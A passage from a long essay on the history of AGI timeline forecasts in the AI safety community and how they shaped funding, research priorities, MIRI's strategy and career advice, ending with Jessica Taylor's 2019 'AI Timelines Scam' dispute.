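| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 40% |

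If Go was never representative, the forecast shouldn't change, however early the win came. Someone who only doubts that it was representative should change their forecast a little. In the earlier example of a safety funder's budget, raising the forecast from 10 to 16 percent would increase the best budget from $40 million to $70 million.

The numbers are invented, but the calculation also shows one way people could go wrong, which is to count only the advances that came earlier than expected. In early 2017 Brundage published forecasts about AI. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) reports that four of them turned out false, and in all four AI had done less than he predicted. For example, he had given a 70 percent chance that AI would reach superhuman level at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a 60 percent chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. A forecaster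 who shortens their timelines because of AlphaGo should also lengthen them somewhat because of results like these.

The same evidence is also easy to count twice. During the match with Lee, Hassabis told an interviewer that learning Go purely from self-play should be possible and would take "maybe a few months" of training. A commenter copied the remark into LessWrong's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* thread. Anyone who believed him in March 2016 already expected much of what AlphaGo Zero showed in October 2017.

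## Private forecasts and the alarm of 2017

In 2017 several people in the community expected AGI much sooner than anything they had published suggested. Most of the evidence for this appeared in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked for evidence against his belief that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had put the median date for AGI at least 30 years away. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who helped start effective altruism, replied with what they remembered or had on file from 2017.

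### The case for five years

MacAskill mentioned a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" and explained it when a reader asked. As he remembered it, a couple of leading AI safety researchers who worked on machine learning, whom he didn't name, had begun to argue for timelines of five years. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people too, though AlphaZero came out only in December and so can't have started the scare. MacAskill added that many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

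The researchers held what MacAskill called a "scaling-first worldview". They expected existing methods to keep becoming more capable as companies gave them more computing power and data. Karnofsky's advisers had tried to judge how many breakthroughs AI still needed. If no more breakthroughs are needed, the date when advanced AI arrives depends mainly on how fast companies can buy and build computers.

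That could be very fast. At the tenfold yearly growth OpenAI later measured, the computing used in the largest training runs would increase 100,000-fold in five years. Costs were rising too quickly for that pace to last much longer, so someone who believed in scaling had a reason to put a lot of probability on the next few years in particular. This may be the source of the five-year figure, but MacAskill doesn't explain it.

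People could think the argument was probably wrong and still find it alarming. Suppose someone gave the scaling view a 20 percent chance of being right and, if it was right, gave AGI an even chance of arriving within five years. They would have to accept at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years, while Karnofsky's published lower bound was 10 percent within twenty years.

### The Foresight workshop

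A document from 2017 supports this account of the scare, given eight years later. On 10 August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology, computer security and AI, held a workshop in San Francisco on when AGI might arrive. Duettmann (2017) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the institute called the meeting because some researchers' timelines were getting shorter. The 22 participants included people from FHI, MIRI, AI Impacts, Google Brain and OpenAI.

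Participants' estimates ran from 0 to 80 years. The zeros came from people who counted human civilisation as a superintelligence or thought that some primitive AGI already existed. Participants gave considerable weight to dates more than 25 years away, but many also put significant probability on earlier dates, and they didn't dismiss the possibility of AGI in 5 to 10 years.

Duettmann explains the change by comparing AGI with three other hard problems. A theory of quantum gravity mostly needs missing insights, which might come at any time or not for decades. Building a living cell from scratch needs an enormous amount of work that scientists can already foresee. Many researchers had thought AGI combined both difficulties. By 2017 they thought it more likely than before that AGI was like a quantum computer, which engineers might build within several decades by refining existing techniques.

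The participants doubted that anyone could estimate the date well. One worry was that a single person's opinion could spread as a rumour, and that people who heard it from several friends would count it several times. The scare was open to this kind of double counting. If two researchers argue that AGI is five years away and ten colleagues shorten their timelines in response, a newcomer may see twelve people who expect AGI soon, even though their views rest on only two arguments, or perhaps one.

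### Eight curves from the Future of Humanity Institute

Ord replied to Yudkowsky with numbers from an exercise he had run in 2017. Well-known FHI staff, not including Bostrom, had each drawn a cumulative probability curve for AGI without seeing one another's curves. Looking at the curves again in December 2025, Ord reported eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. One of the 2034s was his own.

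The median of the eight is 2034, which was 17 years away. Ord called this figure robust, and leaving out any two of the eight would change it by at most half a year. But the median depends more on who took part. If five more colleagues had joined and all had given dates after 2054, it would have been 2054.

Ord gave only the medians, but they set a minimum for the group's average probability. Six of the eight thought AGI had at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Even if the other two gave it no chance, the average was at least 6 × 50 / 8, or 37.5 percent. Karnofsky's lower bound of 10 percent was for the same year and an easier target. In the earlier example of a safety funder's budget, raising the probability from 10 to 37.5 percent would raise the best budget from $40 million to about $178 million.

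All of this comes from Ord, one of the eight participants, who disclosed it during an argument about whether people like him had been too slow to expect AGI. He didn't name the other seven or say how the exercise defined AGI. The eight forecasts may not have been independent, even though people drew their curves separately, because colleagues at a small institute talk to each other. Four FHI researchers were at the Foresight workshop, and some of them may also have drawn curves for Ord.

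### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" came out in October 2017. It argues against waiting for a clear sign before starting work on safety, though some readers took it as an argument that AGI was near. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended the essay and quoted its closing warning about people who don't act until it is too late to help much.

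It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently and been as likely to respond as a student alone, somebody would have responded in 98 percent of the groups.

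The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, and he couldn't remember any alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for going.

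He then argues that people who wait for AGI to look close will probably wait too long, because not seeing how to build something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both were among the best-informed people in the world on their subject. Someone with average knowledge would have been even less able to see the invention coming, because its date depends on what the people on the leading project know.

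According to Yudkowsky, AI researchers also tend to judge how far off advanced AI is by how hard their current work is, even though their tools keep improving. He had asked on Twitter how many years back the whole field could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky doubted that most confident forecasts came from any model of progress. At one conference, after a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result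 at the time was 50 to 60 percent, and within months a paper reported 70 percent. The prediction still stood, but Yudkowsky thought that people who could say what would be impossible in ten years should have had a two-year answer ready.

Yudkowsky argued that no impressive result could serve as the alarm, because whenever a machine does something people thought was hard, someone can argue that the task was easier than it looked. In the case of chess, that argument was largely right. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence really impressed them. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would hold only once AGI existed or was nearly finished.

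He offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine believing that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else believes this too and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier, they were hesitating because of other people's opinions, not because of uncertainty about the date. A funder who compares the chance of early AGI with a threshold, as in the earlier examples, doesn't need anyone else to agree.

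### Objections to the essay

A reader on the website MetaFilter objected to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AI has had the opposite problem from flight and nuclear energy, since it had been predicted to be ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair complaint about the examples. Yudkowsky chose inventions that surprised their makers by coming early, and a balanced list would include Herbert Simon's mistaken forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. Mistakes in both directions still support Yudkowsky's claim that experts' sense of how far off a technology is tells us little, but they give no reason to expect AGI early.

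Someone who worked on applied machine learning replied that seeing no sign of AGI is still evidence, though weak, that it isn't close. Its strength depends on how likely visible signs would be if AGI were close. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is five years away, and that if it is, outsiders have a 50 percent chance of seeing clear signs by now. Seeing none should lower the 10 percent to (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90), or about 5 percent, which is still above the threshold of a funder who uses 2 percent.

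The panel's silence proves less than Yudkowsky wanted, because it is a better argument against great confidence than against long timelines. Another reader pointed out that people can have reasonable long-range expectations without being able to say what will be impossible in two years. Researchers might, for instance, have good reasons to think that a major idea is missing but not know which tasks AI will learn to do in the meantime.

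Oren Etzioni, whose survey of AI fellows Russell and Dafoe had criticised, later argued that particular achievements would give ample warning of AGI, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that this works only if there is plenty of time between the canaries collapsing and AGI arriving. Yudkowsky would add that people would disagree about whether the warning had come.

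The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument may be his assumption that people will feel socially safe acting only after an undeniable sign. The conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar had already made it much more respectable for senior researchers to worry about AI, and neither followed such a sign. When public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, one reader concluded that there had been a fire alarm after all. The rise in concern did make worrying more acceptable, but it didn't produce agreement about how much time was left, so Yudkowsky was only partly wrong.

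### The bet with Bryan Caplan

People have also tried to infer Yudkowsky's timelines from a bet he made in January 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

The bet is about extinction, so it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. If AGI transforms the economy in 2028 but biological humans are still on the Earth's surface in 2030, Caplan wins. He also wins if someone in control of an AGI destroys the world on purpose.

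Yudkowsky has the use of Caplan's $100 for 13 years, so he could accept the bet even if he put the chance of doom by 2030 below 50 percent, although each side stands to gain or lose $100. To double the money in that time, he would need a return of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at a lower rate, the bank loan would have been the better deal whatever he believed, because he wouldn't have had to repay the bank after the end of the world either.

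Yudkowsky explained in a comment that the bet was partly a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to be the one betting on human survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He also admitted that, when he imagined what to ask for, survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably expect. That suggests he thought AGI might come soon, but it doesn't show how likely he thought this was.

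A second bet is more informative about the person who took it. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. The bet has less than four years to run, so Colbourn is borrowing at more than 18 percent a year above inflation, a high rate for a small loan if he expects to repay it.

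### Why the forecasts stayed private

In the replies to the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's 2025 question, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this secret. They feared that if word got out, other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was very dangerous. A company that learned that serious researchers expected AGI in five years might hire more engineers to build it.

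This reason for secrecy applies most strongly to people with the shortest timelines, so it makes published forecasts skew late. Suppose five of ten forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and the other five expect it in 2060, so the median is 2045. If four of the first five keep quiet, the median of the published forecasts is 2060, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything false.

Open Philanthropy kept quiet for a different reason. Another person in the LessWrong discussion had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and had once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member about a belief. The staff member declined to answer, so that grantees wouldn't fit their views to the funder's. The grantee found this frustrating, but declining to answer is a sensible precaution against the echo chamber that worried the Foresight participants, and would hide long timelines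 as readily as short ones.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the case for a five-year timeline, and critics soon complained that the secrecy protected bad arguments. Outsiders who wanted a median date had to rely mostly on surveys.

| Forecast | Made in | 50% date | Public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2012–2013 | 2040 | Yes |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2013 | 2050 | Yes |
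| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | Yes |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2017 | 2061 | Yes |
| Eight FHI staff, AGI | 2017 | 2034 | No |

Secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. The surveys used different definitions, and most machine learning researchers probably expected human-level AI later than FHI's staff did. The size of the gap also depends on the survey. A 2017 report on existential risk that FHI helped produce for Finland's foreign ministry quoted the 2040 median, with a warning that the sample was small and biased. That median was only six years later than the one in Ord's private exercise.

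Still, a reader of the published work could easily have thought that the people most worried about AI expected it to arrive around the middle of the century. Even Yudkowsky, one of the community's central figures, believed something like this about the Oxford group until Ord posted the eight dates.

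## How timelines shaped research priorities and career advice

In 2014, someone who wanted to reduce the risk from AI could start research at once, take a doctorate first, or spend several years persuading others to join. Toby Ord and his Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to work out how the choice should depend on AI timelines, and they reached different conclusions.

### Ord on what to do first

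In July 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the same hour of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it.

Ord's reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant threats poorly and so prepare for them badly. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that another risk was more serious, that the danger came from a different part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

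Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- Course setting means finding out which problems matter and switching to them. A movement heading the wrong way loses more the longer it carries on.
- Self-improvement covers degrees, better-run organisations and political influence, which all pay off for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- Growth means using labour or money now to get more of it later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

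Ord also mentioned "serial depth" as a reason to begin early. Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was less certain of this factor than of the others.

For AI, he took the median dates of 2040 and 2050 from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which left 25 to 35 years. He therefore wanted more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. Career advice might follow the same order, moving from movement building to accumulating flexible resources to specialist technical work. He allowed for some early research, mainly because it could attract academics and donors or show whether a risk was real.

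This is good advice for someone who knows that AI is 30 years away. But the survey's respondents had also given a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022, and a movement that spent the eight years before then recruiting would have produced little research.

### Cotton-Barratt on scarce early work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt focused on the possibility that AI would arrive early, pointing out that many people will be able to work on AI safety if AI arrives in 50 years, but only those already in the field can help if it arrives in ten. The early scenario will get much less work in total, so each extra year of work on it should count for more.

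How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumed nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with the probability spread evenly over those four factors of ten. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done, so the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work people will do before AI arrives.

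Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving early, with 100 researcher-years of safety work done by then, and a 50 percent chance of arriving late, with 2,000 done.

| | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 10% | 50% |
| Total work before AI arrives | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| Gain from one more year if the scenario happens | 0.11 points | 0.0054 points |
| Gain multiplied by the chance of the scenario | 0.011 points | 0.0027 points |

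Early AI is a fifth as likely as later AI, but an extra year of work does 20 times as much good if AI comes early, so the year is worth four times as much when aimed at the early scenario. This advantage shrinks as more people work on the early scenario. After another 300 researcher-years, the total for that scenario would be 400, and the next year of work would be worth the same aimed at either one.

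Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. The median guess was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. Colleagues also thought that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, because people can see that scenario more clearly, and that the later scenario would get ten times as much work. Multiplied together, these estimates made extra work on the soon scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

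He then tried the opposite assumption, that work today draws in more people and the total keeps growing exponentially. A 1 percent boost to the work done so far would then still be a 1 percent boost when AI arrived, whatever the date, so the comparison depended on how much work people had already done on each scenario. The median guess was three times as much on the later one. Work on the earlier scenario was therefore worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on the later one.

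Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario was hugely more valuable to work on than the other, but he leaned weakly towards more work on early AI. He also suspected that people avoided such work because it would probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

The guesses varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. Estimates of the ratio of later to soon work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later, but at least one of his eight colleagues thought it was 1.7 times as likely to come soon as later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a further project he planned, to estimate the quantities properly and recommend which kinds of safety work to prioritize.

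### What could reverse the result

The fourfold advantage in the example disappears if work done now is less than a quarter as useful in the early scenario as in the late one. That is quite possible for a particular person, since a project that takes 25 years is worth nothing if AI arrives in 15.

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done. If it rises with the square root instead, an extra year of work is worth about 12 percent more when aimed at late AI. If every researcher-year adds the same amount, a year aimed at late AI is worth five times as much, because late AI is more likely. If the problem is known to need at least 1,000 researcher-years, adding one year to 100 achieves nothing.

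Uncertainty about how much work other people will do also matters. Suppose the late scenario is equally likely to get 200 or 3,800 researcher-years. The average is still 2,000, but an extra year would be so valuable in the 200-year case that late AI becomes the better target, by about 1.3 to 1. Cotton-Barratt noted that the correct calculation averages 1/*r* rather than *r*, though his simple estimates didn't do this.

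Field-building is the most important alternative. In the example, a year spent recruiting beats a year of research on early AI if it eventually produces more than four researcher-years for the late scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism community's historical growth at 10 to 25 percent a year. If growth is proportional to earlier effort, an initial effort would take between 6 and 15 years to quadruple at those rates.

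That condition is doubtful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the movement's funding grew by roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, but much of that growth came from a few donors' fortunes, which were not the result of recruiting. One of the two funders the paper names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022.

Some work helps whether AI comes early or late, so there is less need to choose between the two scenarios. If research aimed at early AI is just as useful when AI comes late, its advantage over research that helps only with late AI rises from a factor of four to a factor of five.

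### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI had chosen to do foundational research early, contrary to Ord's general advice. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists problems such as how to give an AI preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. In answer to "Why start now?", it says that early work might prove irrelevant but that making no preparations would be a much larger risk.

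MIRI's case depended heavily on serial depth, the factor Ord was least sure about. Its researchers thought they were still too confused to state the central problem precisely, and that they had to clear up some confusions before they could tackle others. If so, ten people who start thirty years before AI arrives may achieve more than a thousand who start ten years before.

MIRI (2016) described this research programme as "agnostic" about when AI would reach human level and whether it would resemble existing machine learning. That May, it announced a second programme, in which three researchers, half the team, would spend most of their time on what to do if methods like those of the day led to AGI. One problem was how a classifier could detect when its training data didn't settle how to classify something. For example, if every training picture with a tank was cloudy and every one without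 a tank was sunny, the classifier should ask for help with a picture of a tank in sunshine.

The new programme focused on the possibility that AGI would arrive early. MIRI's slides from that August (2016) list among their assumptions that AGI might come within 20 years and that focusing on such short timelines was useful. A comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes this scenario as relatively pessimistic, because there might be little time for safety research and the AI might be no easier to understand than then-current deep learning.

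Paul Christiano made a related case in 2016 for working on aligning AI built from existing methods, which he called "prosaic" AI. He argued that such AI could arrive sooner than AI that requires new ideas, and that researchers could already experiment with its ingredients. Cotton-Barratt thought this kind of assumption about the form of AI might make sense for the early scenario, where there isn't time to solve the problem for every possible design.

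MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) that its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. The reasons included growing investment, more researchers openly aiming at AGI, and AlphaGo, which suggested that existing techniques would meet fewer obstacles than expected. The change was modest. Staff views differed, and as a group they still gave a "medium-to-high" probability to AGI not arriving by 2035.

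MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to appear, so relationships with existing ones such as DeepMind and OpenAI mattered more. It also concluded that early AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning, which changed what research was worth doing. MIRI said it had already been making both changes for other reasons, so the new timelines sped them up.

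By December 2017, MIRI was planning to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and to raise its budget from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019 (MIRI 2017). It had previously looked mainly for an unusual kind of mathematician who could work with little supervision. Now it had ideas that engineers could help test, and more money to pay them.

MIRI told supporters in its *2018 Update* (2018) that "haste is essential", but the research it described was not a short cut. MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for optimisation to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Its staff expected outsiders to see no practical interest in the work.

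MIRI responded to the success of deep learning by looking for a replacement. It thought an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on making such systems more robust. Christiano was more hopeful about existing methods. Both camps took the possibility of early AGI seriously but disagreed about how hard deep learning would be to make safe, so a young researcher could not have chosen between them based on timelines alone.

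MIRI also decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Staff wanted to concentrate on research and worried that their ideas might help people build AGI. The worry about helping people build AGI is stronger if AGI is far away, because outsiders then have years to develop the ideas. If deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories could hardly speed it up. MIRI was therefore hurrying because timelines might be short, while keeping secrets partly because they might be long. An organisation that is unsure about timelines can consistently do both, but it faces the drawbacks of both policies. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

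In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), director Nate Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or their own execution. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might come. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020.

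The failure of MIRI's research on new foundations illustrates nearsightedness. MIRI had committed much of its effort to one guess about what would be useful, and because most of the work was secret, few outsiders could have told it that the guess was wrong. The failure doesn't show that shortening its timelines was a mistake. The research was likely to fail under any timeline, and someone who expects AGI within a couple of decades should abandon a slow project sooner.

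### Doctorates, engineering jobs and government

Students faced a smaller version of the same choice, since a doctorate typically takes around five years. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, Cotton-Barratt advised choosing a doctoral topic carefully. He said talented students can often find a supervisor for a subject they consider important, and can then concentrate on learning to write good papers.

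In a simple model, training first is worthwhile only if it makes the student productive enough to make up for the lost years. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, work is useful only until it arrives, and retirement is far enough away to ignore. If *q* is the chance that AGI arrives during the training, the student must become at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as productive. For five years of training, a 5 percent chance of AGI in that time requires a productivity gain of about 5 percent, a 20 percent chance requires 25 percent, and a 50 percent chance requires 100 percent.

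By this measure, even the alarm of 2017 was a weak reason to skip a doctorate. Someone who then saw a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years needed a gain of only 11 percent from the doctorate. Cotton-Barratt's argument raises the required gain, because few others are working on AI safety in the years given up. His advice about topics lowers it, since a student's doctoral research can be useful in itself. If that research is half as useful as a full-time job would be, the gain needed at a 50 percent chance falls from 100 percent to 50 percent.

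Engineers could enter AI safety with less training. MIRI was hiring programmers directly, and it gave people grants to spend three months studying machine learning before moving into safety work. Three months of training is worthwhile on almost any timeline if it leads to a useful job, though it isn't enough to make someone an independent researcher.

A career in government is at the other extreme. In 2014 Ord classed political influence as a general-purpose resource, which keeps its value even if the danger differs from the one people prepared for. Political influence is also slow to build. Forethought points out that helping candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because politicians need time to reach more powerful posts.

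### The argument in 2026

By 2026 "short timelines" often meant two to five years, but people were still arguing over the same considerations. Forethought's note, which it describes as rough, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt had left out, which is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. Forethought judges that a world that avoids takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress could leave power in a few hands. It judges the 2045 scenario worse than both, mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence.

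A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Donors probably don't, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. I put little weight on the numbers, which are guesses about the value of whole futures, but the difference between researchers and donors doesn't depend on the exact figures.

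Ord returned to the subject that March in *Broad Timelines* (2026), arguing that experts disagree so much that nobody should plan around either a short or a long timeline. His own median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He used the term for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals are wrong.

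Ord wanted governments and academics to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he thought people already working on AI risk were preparing heavily for that, and were probably neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as doctorates, new research fields and books. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI by then at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. He almost did not write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it is still their best option about half the time after allowing for timelines.

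This is close to his 2014 advice, although he no longer assumed he had 25 to 35 years. He now argued that slow projects are worth doing if they are better than the alternatives on average, even if many finish too late.

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who gave a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. On those odds, if automation makes a book useless, the book loses half its value rather than a fifth. The commenter gave three other reasons for most people to focus on short timelines: the near future is easier to plan for, it is probably more dangerous, and work aimed at it tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a distant date transfers less well.

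Another reader doubted that the community was hedging at all outside technical alignment. People were researching many other problems AI might cause, but this reader had seen almost no reports on how to solve them if timelines were short. The best answer the reader had found was to pause AI development.

A student on leave from a master's degree argued against returning to it. After weighting each period by how much difference extra work would make, the student put only 13 percent of the weight on dates after 2036. A better-trained person would do more good in those later years, but so would everyone else by then, and it seemed better to start work now with less training.

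A sceptical reader objected to the claim that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if AI comes later. The reader said that Anthropic and others had used the same reasoning to justify building frontier AI, arguing that it could come soon and so people who care about safety should be at the forefront. If AI was not going to come soon, the reader argued, their work may have brought it closer.

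## The 2019 dispute over incentives and short timelines

On 11 July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI and philosophy, published "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong. She argued that money, fear of rivals and the way AI researchers treat their critics were all pushing estimates of AGI's arrival too early. Milan Griffes (2019) shared the essay on the EA Forum the same day in a link post of the same name, and the LessWrong version drew more than a hundred comments.

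Taylor began with a conversation about an unnamed AI organisation. The organisation had said that AGI would probably come within 20 years, but that it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had gone straight to the most likely explanation. She described her evidence as highly suggestive but short of proof.

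### How estimates might drift early

Anyone who asks for a large grant has to claim that the project is worth the money, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is close. Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in a 2009 talk that researchers would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project later won €1.3 billion from the European Union. Taylor writes that people widely considered it a failure by 2013, which is too early, since the European Commission only chose it for funding in January of that year. Still, the project never produced a simulated brain. The case shows that a project can get money despite an unrealistic date, but not that it got the money because of that date or that anyone with a later date missed out on funding.

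Fear of rivals can have the same effect. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million trying to create AI with computers that ran many logical deductions in parallel. American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department started a long programme that included self-steering tanks. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. As it wound down in 1992, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues may have overstated the threat to get more government funding. This is Taylor's best example because people in the field described the motive, though anonymously and ten years later.

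Taylor saw the same pattern in conversations about AI risk. People told her that DeepMind, China or someone else would soon build AGI carelessly, so a more careful group had to build it first and discuss strategy in private. She thought these claims had little evidence, and compared them to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles, which she called a lie by the US Air Force. A reader objected that the page she cited described failed intelligence and political manipulation, but didn't establish that anyone had lied.

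### The treatment of Dreyfus and Marcus

Taylor also argued that AI researchers punish people who doubt them. After Hubert Dreyfus published his critique of AI in 1965, Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher, accused him of taking every quotation out of context. Herbert Simon resented the prestige the paper gained from carrying the name of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Dreyfus recalled that AI colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a point of eating with him in public.

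Her modern example was Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no way of representing causes and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In 2018 Marcus tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio seemed to agree. Several researchers replied sharply:

- Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were.
- Yann LeCun said that he and others had made the same points for a long time, but were trying to do something about them.
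- Steven Hansen of DeepMind suggested submitting papers to NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, rather than writing for the *New Yorker*.

Taylor thought that requiring critics to offer a solution protects short timelines from criticism. Someone who says that deep learning won't lead to AGI has to propose another method that might, which gives people a new reason to expect AGI soon.

That would be a real distortion, but the exchange is weak evidence of such a rule. Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments that the tweet was mostly Marcus saying "I told you so", so it was natural for people to dispute who had said it first. Lipton, who also joined the discussion, agreed with many of Taylor's points but said she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor apologised and added a note to the essay.

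Other readers noticed that researchers had attacked Dreyfus for not sharing their belief that AGI was close, but attacked Marcus partly for suggesting, wrongly in their view, that anyone serious believed it was. Taylor answered that the criticism of Marcus looked like a dishonest switch from implying something to insisting that everybody knows it is false, and that some people clearly did believe AGI was close. But LeCun, at least, had been consistent, since he had told the public that it was simply wrong to see AlphaGo as significant progress towards general intelligence.

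### What Taylor did not claim

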